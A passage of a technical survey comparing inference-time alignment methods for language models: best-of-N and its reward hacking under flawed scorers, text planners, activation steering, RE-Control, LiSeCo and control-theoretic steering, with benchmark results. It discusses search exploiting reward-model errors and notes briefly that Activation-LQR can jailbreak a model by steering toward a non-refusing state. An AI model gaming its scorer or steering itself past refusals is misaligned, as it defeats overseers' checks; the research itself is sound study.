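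By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than the paper's own alternative. Well-tuned best-of-N also does better in the flawed-response example, where its average quality peaks at about 2.1, compared with 1.5 for the chi-squared method at its best setting. This is because best-of-N depends only on how the scorer ranks the responses, not on the size of its errors.

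A large N can still do harm. In the example, the win rate falls from 90 percent with 100 samples to 38 percent with 1,000. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalises probability only where it exceeds a set multiple M of the base model's, and they prove that its performance does not decay as N grows.

Other work looks for the right amount of search or a better way to choose. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) says that true reward inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of methods, including best-of-N, but the bell-curve example shows that a fall also requires certain kinds of scorer error. The paper proposes hedging, and its HedgeTune algorithm looks for the setting at which true reward peaks. Finding that peak requires some independent evidence of quality, which is missing when a scorer is the only measure of quality.

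*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked, instead of always taking the top one. Predictive-Decoding chooses among its rollouts in the same way. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N, based on the intuition that reward hacking comes from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

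Most of this theory assumes independent samples from the base model, which doesn't hold for planners that search in rounds. If one badly overrated response gets nearly all the weight in AISP, the next round samples noise around the noise that produced that response. AISP can therefore find more responses of the same kind, and its penalty for moving away from the base model has almost no effect at the tuned settings. TMPC similarly puts high-scoring segments into the next prompt. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it is under the base model, but this limit doesn't apply to AISP or TMPC, so the same number of samples may expose them to more of the scorer's mistakes.

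### TMPC with a worse reward model

Wang and colleagues tested how TMPC copes with an imperfect scorer on long answers. In one run, they replaced their reward model with GRM, which picked the preferred response in 77.5 percent of validation pairs, compared with 83.8 percent for the original. In another, they added random noise with a variance of 1 to the original model's scores. These are the average rewards after each round:

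| Scorer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 4.359 | 4.533 | 4.595 |
| Weaker reward model | 4.144 | 4.272 | 4.332 |
| Original with noise | 4.295 | 4.443 | 4.457 |

The comparison is valid only if the original reward model graded all three runs, which is unclear from the description of the test. If it did, using the weaker model lowered the reward by 0.26 points and adding noise lowered it by 0.14, but the reward still rose in every round. That would be some evidence that TMPC doesn't collapse as soon as its scorer gets worse.

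The loss from noise is surprisingly small. If the ten final candidates had true scores with a standard deviation of half a point, noise of this size in the final choice would lower the true score of the chosen one by about 0.4 points. Either the candidates' true scores were much closer together than that, or the noise affected only the choice of segments.

Random noise is the harmless kind of error because it overrates one segment and underrates the next, with no pattern that a search could exploit. A reward model that overrates invented details will do so in every segment and every round, so the planner can accumulate them. GRM presumably has biases of this sort, which makes it a more relevant test than random noise. But TMPC generates only ten responses per prompt, which may be too few to expose them, since best-of-N with a weak scorer may fail only after hundreds or thousands. Grading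 with the original reward model would also miss any bias that the two models share.

Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance to noise to the buffer, which they say gradually filters out low-quality subgoals as stronger segments replace weaker ones. This holds for weak segments that receive low scores. But the buffer keeps the segments with the highest scores, so a segment that gets in because noise raised its score is also harder to replace. If TMPC rescored stored segments with fresh noise, it would expose some of these errors, but not systematic ones.

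Other parts of TMPC probably give more protection. Rewriting the segments may remove some oddities that had raised their scores, and the planner scores each complete response before choosing one. But the same reward model scores both the segments and the complete responses, so neither score is an independent check. Wang and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated rewards can reinforce spurious patterns, and recommend auditing reward models before use. A stronger test of the buffer would use a reward model with a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, run many more rounds, and have people or an unrelated model grade the results.

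## Steering the model's internal states

A developer who runs a language model can change its output by adding numbers to its hidden states, which the model computes between reading the prompt and producing the next token. Researchers call this activation steering. The model writes only one response, so the developer doesn't need to generate and compare dozens of rollouts.

A language model is a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B), each of which changes the hidden state at every token and passes it on. AISP adds numbers to the hidden state from the last layer, but it finds them by generating and scoring complete responses. The other steering methods calculate their changes from the hidden states themselves.

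### Steering vectors

The simplest method starts with two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as friendly and hostile messages. The developer runs the model on both sets, records the hidden states at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average state for friendly prompts − average state for hostile prompts.

This difference is the steering vector. While the model writes, a program adds it to the hidden state h at the same layer,

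h′ = h + α · v,

where α is the strength.

Activation steering has several versions. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) describes contrastive activation addition as using prompts that are each paired with one completion that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, then adding the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Activation Addition (ActAdd) can use just one pair of prompts, such as "hate" and "love". Directional ablation removes the part of the hidden state that points along the vector.

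Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, the first for friendliness and the second for how strongly the grammar calls for an adjective. Two friendly prompts give the states (3, 2) and (1, 4), and two hostile ones give (2, 1) and (0, 5). The averages are (2, 3) and (1, 3), so the steering vector, which is their difference, is (1, 0). The second number varies a lot between prompts, but its average is the same in both groups. If the friendly prompts had also been longer, the vector would push towards length as well.

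The model has now written "Your essay is", and its last hidden state is (0, 2). For a state (a, b), let the token scores be −a + 2b for "bad", a + 1.5b for "promising" and 2a − b for "thanks". The softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Strength α | Steered state | "bad" | "promising" | "thanks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | 73% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 5% | 91% | 5% |
| 5 | (5, 2) | 0% | 50% | 50% |
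| 8 | (8, 2) | 0% | 5% | 95% |

At a steering strength of 2, the model writes a friendlier sentence. At 8, it writes "Your essay is thanks", because the push toward friendliness outweighs grammar. The next token gets the same push, so the text may well keep repeating the same word. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports steady shifts in behaviour on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but also that too much strength can cause degeneration or loss of fluency.

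A fixed vector also gives an already friendly sentence the same push as a hostile one, so a strength that suits one may be too much for the other. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) sorts steering methods by how much they depend on the model's current state. Conditional activation steering is one step above a constant push, since it applies the vector only if the prompt's hidden state resembles a chosen condition. In another variant, a controller resets the strength for each chunk of text according to earlier measurements. RE-Control goes further and computes a new push for every token.

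### RE-Control: a value for every hidden state

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, treat the hidden states as the state of a dynamical system, which is a system whose next state depends on its present one. The state sₜ has two parts. One is the last hidden state oₜ. The other, hₜ, contains the keys and values, numbers the model stores for earlier tokens so that later ones can refer back to them. A control signal uₜ changes the last hidden state before the model draws a token yₜ:

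yₜ is drawn from softmax(W(oₜ + uₜ)), and then (hₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = f(hₜ, yₜ).

Here W is the model's final layer, and f is the rest of the language model. The random draw of the token plays the part of a disturbance. In the text planners' formulation, the next state is certain because the planner chooses the words, but RE-Control only shifts the odds. Its aim is to

maximise (average reward) − λ · (‖u₁‖² + ‖u₂‖² + …),

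so large changes carry a price, as in the KL-regularised objective.

RE-Control estimates the final reward with a value function V, which Kong and colleagues train to satisfy the Bellman equation:

- V(sₜ) = the average of V(sₜ₊₁) over the possible next tokens, if the response isn't finished
- V(sₜ) = r(x, y), if it is.

Suppose the model has written "Hacking a bank account", and the next word will be "is" with probability 0.3 or "requires" with probability 0.7. If the state after "is" has a value of 3 and the state after "requires" has a value of 1, the present state has a value of 1.6.

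For training, the unmodified model writes a response to each prompt and a reward model scores it. A network with two or three layers then learns to estimate the reward at each token. It is trained to make each estimate match the next one and the final estimate match the actual reward, which spreads information about the ending back to earlier tokens. Because the training responses come from the unmodified model, V predicts the reward if that model finishes the text without steering, as InferenceGuard's critic does. Policy iteration, the textbook procedure, would then collect responses from the steered model, train again and repeat. Kong and colleagues stop after one round to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

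At run time, the system starts with u = 0 at each token and repeats

u ← u + a · ∇V(s + u)

n times. The gradient ∇V gives the direction in which the estimated value rises fastest, and a is the step size. For Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023, the researchers took 30 steps of size 0.5 at every token. The price λ doesn't appear in this rule. Instead, the small number of steps limits the change, which can't be longer than n times a times the steepest slope of V.

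In all their experiments, Kong and colleagues changed only the last hidden state. In the formula above, u is not an input to f, so this change can influence the text only through the next token. As tested, RE-Control is therefore close to guided decoding, except that it shifts the scores of all tokens at once instead of rating a few candidates.

This also exposes a weakness of the value function. V learns which hidden states tend to precede good endings, but not which changes cause them. For example, a state may score well because the user asked a harmless question. Moving another state in that direction would raise V's estimate without improving the answer.

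### Data needs and 2024 results

The value function needs many examples. Kong and colleagues used about 349,000 training prompts for SHP, the collection of Reddit questions, and up to 161,000 for HH-RLHF, with one response per SHP prompt. Kanai and colleagues cite the storage and compute this data requires as a reason to avoid a value function. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes at half precision, so storing one for every token in 349,000 responses of 128 tokens would take roughly 370 gigabytes. A new preference requires new scores and a new value function, but the language model's weights stay the same.

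These are the original results. Each cell contains the average reward, followed by the percentage of responses that GPT-4 rated above the preferred response in the dataset:

| Method | Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B, SHP | Llama-3-8B, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 5.89 / 57.6 | 3.44 / 42.3 | −5.68 / 40.3 | −4.64 / 56.3 |
| Fixed vector | 5.91 / 64.3 | 3.45 / 52.6 | −5.65 / 49.3 | −4.49 / 57.0 |
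| Guided decoding with a value function | 6.11 / 74.6 | 4.40 / 49.6 | −5.62 / 41.0 | −4.41 / 64.0 |
| RE-Control | 6.21 / 75.6 | 3.51 / 58.0 | −5.38 / 58.0 | −4.39 / 71.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 5.91 / 66.0 | 4.01 / 52.3 | −4.83 / 56.6 | −4.45 / 59.6 |
| RE-Control with the instruction | 6.27 / 80.3 | 4.08 / 62.6 | −4.63 / 63.6 | −4.14 / 77.0 |

The fixed vector in the second row comes from a linear model that predicts reward from the hidden state. RE-Control beat it by 5 to 14 points in GPT-4's ratings, which is good evidence for adapting the intervention to the state. The comparison with guided decoding is less clear. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 rated responses to 300 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of nearly three points, and the one-point lead for Vicuna is too small to be good evidence of a difference. For Falcon, guided decoding had a much higher reward but a lower rating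 from GPT-4, and its text was more repetitive.

Prompting the model with a one-sentence request for helpful, detailed and polite answers raised the reward more than RE-Control did for Falcon and for Vicuna on SHP, with almost no extra computation. The two methods can be combined, and GPT-4 rated the combination highest in every column.

Steering itself added little time. Generating 32 responses at a time, Vicuna took 0.85 hours on the HH-RLHF test with RE-Control and 0.60 hours without it. The relative overhead is larger for smaller batches.

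Larger steps raised the reward at first and then lowered it. When Kong and colleagues raised the settings too far, coherence and diversity scores fell almost to zero. They interpret this as over-optimisation, and it's the same failure as "Your essay is thanks". The value function was trained only on unaltered hidden states, so its estimates for heavily altered ones are unreliable. To avoid this problem, they chose the step size and number of steps that gave the highest sum of reward, coherence and diversity on 1,000 held-out prompts.

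Later work learns or computes the adjustment differently. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps RE-Control's network and gradient steps but also trains on the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses, with an added loss for the margin between them. RE-Control's value function learned only from the scores of single responses, although both datasets consist of comparisons. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) introduces SEA, which uses no value function and optimises the reward directly by gradient steps in a continuous space instead of editing one token at a time.

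### Keeping a state in an allowed region

RE-Control pushes a hidden state towards a higher value but doesn't define which states are acceptable. Linear Semantic Control (LiSeCo; Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) defines an allowed region and makes the smallest change that brings a state into it, leaving the state unchanged if it is already there. Cheng and Amo Alonso use *steering* for a push in a promising direction and *control* for a method that guarantees where the hidden state ends up.

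First, the developer trains a probe for each layer. This is a small classifier that estimates from the hidden state x how likely the text is to be toxic, for example:

probability of toxicity = σ(w · x),

where w is a learned list of weights and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If p is the highest probability allowed, LiSeCo looks for the shortest vector θ for which σ(w · (x + θ)) is at most p. When the state exceeds the limit, the solution is

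θ = (log(p/(1 − p)) − w · x) / ‖w‖² · w.

This vector runs straight from x to the nearest point on the boundary. For example, if the weights w are (3, 4) and the state x is (1, 0.5), the product w · x is 5, so the probe gives a probability of 99.3 percent. With a limit of 50 percent, θ is (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1 and moves the state to (0.4, −0.3), exactly on the boundary. With a limit of 1 percent, θ has the same direction but a length of 1.9. The formula needs no gradient steps and takes almost no time to compute.

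Solving the full problem means finding the smallest total change across all layers, accounting for how a push at one layer affects the later ones. Cheng and Amo Alonso consider this problem too irregular to solve during generation and think it requires too much computation, so LiSeCo treats each layer separately. Each correction is the smallest possible for its layer, but the total may be larger than necessary. For instance, the next layer may undo part of a push, and LiSeCo then has to push again.

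The method places a hard constraint on the hidden state. Every correction leaves the probe's score within the limit by construction, and measurements confirmed this for every range and model tested. This guarantees control over the text only if the attribute corresponds to a linear function of the hidden state at every point the model can reach, and the probe has learned that function perfectly. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that this rarely holds. Their best probes were right about 90 percent of the time for toxicity and a little over 80 percent for sentiment.

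Tighter limits led to fewer toxic or negative continuations for Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but even the tightest limits did not eliminate them. Each toxicity test had fewer than 190 prompts, and the classifier that graded the output had also supplied the labels for training the probes.

Switching from English to Spanish worked better, and it shows how the method depends on its training data. The probes learned from about 2,000 sentences from news, travel guides and textbooks. The table gives the average probability, according to a language classifier, that the steered text was Spanish:

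| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Parliamentary debates | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Program code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Gemma often switched to French or Portuguese instead. A probe trained only on English and Spanish isn't trained to distinguish Spanish from related languages, so the model's internal states can satisfy the constraint while the text is in the wrong language. LiSeCo also worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted attribute. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore recommend using it to prevent unwanted attributes rather than to correct them after they appear.

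### Feedback controllers

Many thermostats and industrial valves use proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control. Such a controller measures the error e, the gap between the target and the actual value, and combines three responses to it. Applied to the layers of a language model, the push at layer k is

uₖ = K_p · eₖ + K_i · (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) + K_d · (eₖ − eₖ₋₁),

where the three constants K set the strength of each response. The first term reacts to the present error. The second grows for as long as an error persists, and the third dampens sudden changes.

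*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary steering vectors correspond to the proportional term alone. Proportional control is known to leave a gap between the state and its target when something keeps pushing the state away, because the correction shrinks as the gap does. Suppose each layer moves the state 1 unit away from the target, and the controller removes half of the current gap. The gap settles at 2, where the controller removes 1 unit per layer, as much as the layer adds. The integral term fixes this by building up until the gap is gone, but it tends to overshoot, and the derivative term reduces the overshoot.

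Nguyen and colleagues prove that proportional steering keeps the error bounded for suitable values of K_p. Under mild conditions, a proportional error remains if the disturbance settles to a nonzero constant. As expected, in both Qwen2.5-3B and an untrained 150-layer model, the error levelled off above zero with proportional control and ended near zero with all three terms. However, the theory describes long-run behaviour, and a 32-layer model may produce its token before the error has settled.

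The error eₖ is also an average, the difference at layer k between the mean hidden states for two sets of training prompts after steering at the earlier layers. The developer computes all the pushes in advance, and they stay the same during generation whatever the user asks. The feedback therefore improves the steering vectors, but it doesn't correct the response the model is writing. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) make this criticism in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* and call the result effectively open-loop, the engineering term for control without measurement.

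Nguyen and colleagues report that PID steering consistently outperformed existing methods. In toxicity tests by Skifstad and colleagues, however, the integral and derivative terms made little difference. PID produced toxic text slightly less often than Mean-AcT, which uses only the proportional term, on Llama-3-8B (0.70 against 0.72 percent), but more often on Gemma-2-2B (0.86 against 0.50 percent). On Qwen-2.5-14B, neither improved on the unmodified model's 3.26 percent. Skifstad and colleagues developed a competing method and tuned the baselines themselves.

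### Optimal control across layers

The competing method, Activation-LQR, adapts the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller from 1960. It measures the actual hidden state during generation and accounts for how later layers will change the effect of each adjustment.

The model of the dynamics is a set of matrices. Let δₖ be the difference between the hidden state at layer k and a reference state, the average for prompts with the wanted behaviour. For small differences,

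δₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖ · δₖ + uₖ,

where uₖ is the push and Aₖ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the layer's output changes with each number in its input. The regulator then chooses the pushes that minimise the sum, over all layers, of the squared differences and the squared pushes, with adjustable weights on each. An exact solution exists, and a program finds it by working backwards from the last layer.

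A single layer with a one-number state shows what the model adds. Suppose the gap is 1, the layer multiplies it by A, and the regulator chooses a push u to minimise (A + u)² + u². The best push is −A/2, which is −1 if the layer would double the gap and −0.25 if it would halve it. A controller based only on the present gap would use the same push in both cases.

Skifstad and colleagues don't steer the whole state, only its strength along a steering vector. Let vₖ be the difference in means at layer k, scaled to length 1. The target strength is βₖ = λ · μₖ, where μₖ is the original length of the difference and λ is a setting chosen by the user. The control law is

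uₖ = (βₖ − vₖ · zₖ) · Kₖvₖ,

where zₖ is the measured hidden state and Kₖ is the matrix from the backward calculation. The bracket is the remaining error. If the state already has the target strength, the push is zero, and if it overshoots, the push reverses. Since Kₖvₖ doesn't depend on the text, the system can compute it once. At run time, Activation-LQR is then a fixed vector for each layer with a strength that depends on the current state.

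Reusing the same matrices for every prompt works only if each layer acts in roughly the same way on different states. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. The similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but only about 0.5 in the middle layers, even for related prompts. This weakens the approximation in the middle layers, where Cheng and Amo Alonso found that attributes such as sentiment are easiest to read.

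The guarantee is a bound on how far the state can be from the reference:

‖δₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖ · ‖δ₁‖ + the sum over earlier layers i of ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖ · (‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ · ‖δᵢ‖²).

Φ describes how the steered layers shrink or magnify an error on its way to layer k, εᵢ is the mismatch between the reference path and what the model computes, and Lᵢ measures how strongly a layer curves away from its linear approximation. A similar bound covers the error in the strength along vₖ. The proof assumes that every layer is smooth and has bounded curvature near the reference. The bound tightens from layer to layer only if the steered layers shrink errors fast enough to offset the approximation error.

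In the test on Gemma-2-2B, the errors stayed within the bound at every layer. But the researchers estimated each Lᵢ from the largest value in a sample, so an unusual prompt could produce a larger one. Like LiSeCo's guarantee, this one covers the hidden states and not the generated text.

For the toxicity test, the models continued 1,000 prompts in each of five runs. To check for side effects, the researchers measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and perplexity (lower is better). These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

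| Method | Toxic continuations | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 5.14% | 66.0% | 6.7 |
| ActAdd | 0.56% | 47.8% | 12.6 |
| PID, computed in advance | 0.70% | 66.8% | 7.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.70% | 58.6% | 8.7 |
| PID with live measurement | 0.66% | 65.8% | 8.1 |
| Activation-LQR | 0.12% | 67.1% | 8.4 |

ActAdd lost 18 points on MMLU, which shows how much a strong fixed push can reduce accuracy. ODESteer is one of the barrier methods, which apply the idea of CBF-LLM to hidden states. The most informative comparison is between Activation-LQR and the second PID controller, which Skifstad and colleagues built to steer toward the same target using the same live measurements. The PID controller left 33 toxic continuations in 5,000, while Activation-LQR left six. They differ in that only Activation-LQR uses a model of the layers, so anticipation seems to help. Activation-LQR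 also had a lower rate of toxic continuations on Gemma-2-2B (0.18 against 0.80 percent) and Qwen-2.5-14B (0.12 against 0.60), but only slightly lower on Qwen-2.5-32B (0.22 against 0.28).

The side effects were larger when the goal was truthfulness. The score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Activation-LQR raised this score from 53.2 to 76.3 percent for Qwen-2.5-14B and from 55.3 to 84.7 percent for Qwen-2.5-32B, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about seven points for both models. Language models trained for the task judged whether the TruthfulQA answers were true and informative, and they can make errors like those of a reward model.

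The method works equally well for jailbreaking. Skifstad and colleagues also used it this way, with a target state in which the model doesn't refuse. Anyone with a model's weights can do the same. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) applies the regulator to world action models to make them less sensitive to irrelevant features.

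### Prediction without written-out futures

Text planners predict by writing rollouts, which a reward model, a program or a person can examine. Steering methods replace these rollouts with predictions that take much less compute but are harder to inspect.

RE-Control replaces generated continuations with a learned number, V, that summarises all the ways the unmodified model might finish the text. Control engineers do something similar when they shorten a predictive controller's horizon and add an estimated cost for everything beyond it. RE-Control can be understood as the extreme case, which optimises one token and uses the estimate for the rest of the response. If V is inaccurate for a state, the system has no rollout that could reveal the error.

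Activation-LQR uses a local linear model, and its horizon is the remaining layers for the current token. It predicts how a change at layer 10, for example, will affect layer 30, but not how it will affect the next token. The system applies the controller again for each token, so it can respond to the text generated so far without having planned for it. LiSeCo and PID steering correct the state at each layer without predicting the effect on later layers.

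An operator cannot tell from any of these predictions whether the finished response will show the wanted behaviour. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) proposes letting the steered model write a few tokens, then predicting from their hidden states whether the steering attempt will succeed. If the prediction is reliable, an operator could abandon a failing attempt then and try a different steering strength.

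## Search over outputs and internal steering compared

RE-Control, which adjusts the last hidden state at every token to raise a predicted reward, is a baseline in the papers on both TMPC and AISP. Wang and colleagues ran it with the same language model and the same reward model as TMPC. These are the scores for translating Chinese fiction, with the share of text that had no counterpart in brackets:

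| Target language | Unmodified model | RE-Control | TMPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.36 (10.5%) | 86.39 (7.1%) | 94.62 (0.0%) |
| Russian | 86.28 (4.2%) | 84.97 (5.8%) | 91.53 (1.2%) |
| German | 88.97 (4.4%) | 87.16 (6.0%) | 91.73 (2.4%) |

TMPC led RE-Control by 4.6 to 8.2 points. RE-Control beat the unmodified model only in English, and only because it omitted less of the text. Its matched English text averaged 93.0, against 94.2 for the unmodified model. Wang and colleagues write that RE-Control performed well on translation, which is hard to reconcile with the Russian and German scores.

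They also report that the value function did not train well on HH-RLHF with their reward model, so any comparison on long answers is weak evidence about how steering performs when it works as intended. Too little data is one possible cause. Kong and colleagues, who developed RE-Control, used up to 161,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, while the TMPC experiments drew on a training set of 6,000. An operator could have the same problem, so it still counts against the method as a difficulty in setting it up.

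### A gap of eight points

The gap in the AISP paper is much larger. On the Reddit questions in SHP, with Llama-3-8B and the UltraRM reward model, Kanai and colleagues report an average reward of −9.28 for RE-Control and −1.39 for AISP. But AISP's figure is for the best of 1,024 responses to each prompt. Kanai and colleagues give no sample budget for RE-Control, which by design generates one response. Best-of-N with 1,024 samples scored −2.38, so sampling many responses and keeping the best is enough to account for 6.9 points of the 7.9-point gap.

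RE-Control also barely steered the model in this test. Its estimated KL divergence from the base model was 0.172, close to the bound of 0.19 for choosing the better of two ordinary responses. If rewards follow a bell curve, a change that small can raise the average reward by at most about 0.6 standard deviations, whereas the best of 1,024 responses is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Kanai and colleagues don't report a score for the unmodified model, so it is unclear whether RE-Control improved on it.

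On HH-RLHF, some runs had the opposite problem. The diversity score in this table falls towards zero when a text keeps repeating itself:

| Model and scorer | SHP: reward | SHP: diversity | HH-RLHF: reward | HH-RLHF: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraRM | −9.28 | 0.84 | −7.54 | 0.78 |
| Vicuna-7B, UltraRM | −5.67 | 0.84 | −4.43 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B, UltraRM | −9.97 | 0.86 | −9.00 | 0.35 |
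| Llama-3-8B, Eurus | −9.62 | 0.79 | −11.28 | 0.28 |
| Vicuna-7B, Eurus | −5.24 | 0.86 | −10.24 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-4B, Eurus | −10.1 | 0.85 | −10.81 | 0.00 |

AISP's diversity on HH-RLHF was between 0.76 and 0.87. With the Eurus reward model, RE-Control's output on that dataset was also almost unrelated to the prompt. Kanai and colleagues tuned the learning rate of the value function but took the other settings from the public code. If those settings include the size and number of the steering steps, they may have been wrong for these models. Eurus's scores have a much wider spread than UltraRM's, so the same step size would push the hidden state further. That doesn't explain why RE-Control's text stayed varied on SHP.

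Both comparisons come from developers of competing methods. They are good evidence that RE-Control is difficult to set up, but weak evidence of how well steering can work. The same caution applies to Kong and colleagues' own tests of RE-Control against guided decoding.

### What an equal comparison would need

A fair test would give both methods the same language model, reward model, prompts and computing time. In Wang and colleagues' timings, a long answer took 40 seconds with RE-Control and 8 seconds with the plain model. In 80 seconds, an operator could generate two steered answers or ten plain ones and keep the best. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of ten answers averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of two averages 0.56. Steering would therefore have to raise the average reward by about one standard deviation to match the plain model. A fixed steering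 vector would need a much smaller gain, because it adds almost no time.

Researchers also have to decide which computation to count. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) notes that best-of-N uses most of its computation to generate text, while token-level scoring uses it to evaluate candidate tokens. Its method, SIA, scores tokens rather than changing hidden states. By intervening at about a fifth of the positions, SIA matched best-of-8 with roughly twice the computation of ordinary generation. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), the planner AdaSearch beat best-of-N with the same decoding budget, raising Llama-2-7B's win rate on a set of harmful questions by more than 9 percent. Comparisons between steering and search could also give both methods equal budgets.

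Training a value function is more worthwhile when the system will answer many prompts. Training RE-Control's value function for SHP required about 349,000 responses. AISP generates that many while answering 341 prompts, and TMPC while answering about 35,000. Training would soon save computation for a busy service, but it might not for a researcher with a few hundred prompts.

Best-of-N with a well-chosen N should be among the baselines, since Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal for win rate under minimal conditions. Steering needs its own controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares a steering vector with others of the same length and with vectors computed after shuffling the labels on the training examples. If a shuffled-label vector works equally well, the improvement didn't come from the direction the method was supposed to learn. A grader not used in the search or the training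 should score the results.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with simpler ways of changing a model's behaviour, using 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction and work the concept into its answer. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, using five to choose the strength and the other five to evaluate it.

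A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the ratings is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but an answer that is full of bridges and ignores the question scores nothing. These are the averages over two sets of tests per model:

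| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, trained edits to hidden states | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means steering vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits hidden states into many separate features, whose directions can serve as steering vectors. Steering with these features did worst here, and the ordinary steering vector did little better. Prompting was the best method overall. It improved greatly with the larger model, but the trained vector did not improve as much.

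How far steering fell behind depends partly on which methods count as steering. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning, but it learns to edit hidden states, and a later benchmark classifies it as activation steering. LoReFT tied with prompting on the smaller model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to help choose the features, their sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's score, which is still well below prompting's on the larger model.

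*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes A-PSR, a method that beat prompting on AxBench. A-PSR trains its interventions to imitate a prompt's effect on the hidden states, and varies their strength from token to token. But the only side effects AxBench measures are changes in relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models with SteerScope, a suite that also covers mathematics, general knowledge, refusals, social bias and truthfulness. On the larger model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points, with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures.

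In SteerScope, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt also caused greater side effects. Those side effects may be justified when a weak effect is useless. In other languages, steering often still produced the intended effect, but relevance and fluency fell further than in English.

Other work suggests that developers can reduce the damage. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) presents SKOP, which kept over 95 percent of the effect of ordinary steering on the model's attention queries while limiting the loss on general benchmarks to under 10 percent. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports severe accuracy losses on MMLU from steering with individual features, but leaves open whether weaker steering would avoid them.

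Neither AxBench nor SteerScope includes best-of-N or a text planner, so their results can't be used to rank output search against internal steering. They show that any test comparing the two needs prompting as a baseline, as Kong and colleagues' results already suggested. Getting a model to mention a bridge is also a different task from getting it to write a more helpful answer. Both benchmarks used small models from 2024.

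### Prompts that move the wrong way

A steering vector can improve the average result while moving many individual prompts in the wrong direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured how vectors changed the gap between the scores of an answer that showed the wanted behaviour and one that didn't. The gap moved in the wrong direction for 29 to 43 percent of samples, depending on how the researchers wrote the training prompts. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, it did so for about half of the samples.

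Steering vectors worked better when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions. A developer can easily check this before using a vector, and so partly predict how well it will work.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises related tests by Tan and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, so much of the problem seems to come from the behaviour or its dataset. Some of the problem came from the models' preference for particular answers, such as "A" over "B". Extra instructions in the prompt weakened the effect of steering. Vectors transferred best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering, so they worked best where operators needed them least. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) argues for testing whether control survives realistic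 changes to the prompt instead of demonstrating control on clean prompts.

TMPC guards against this kind of failure by keeping its first response as a candidate. A steering method that generates only one response has no other response to select.

### The two families side by side

| | Search over outputs | Internal steering |
|---|---|---|
| Access | text and a scorer, though AISP also needs hidden states | hidden states, which usually means having the weights |
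| Training | none for the planner itself, but often a reward model or critic | from a few dozen examples for a vector to hundreds of thousands of responses for RE-Control |
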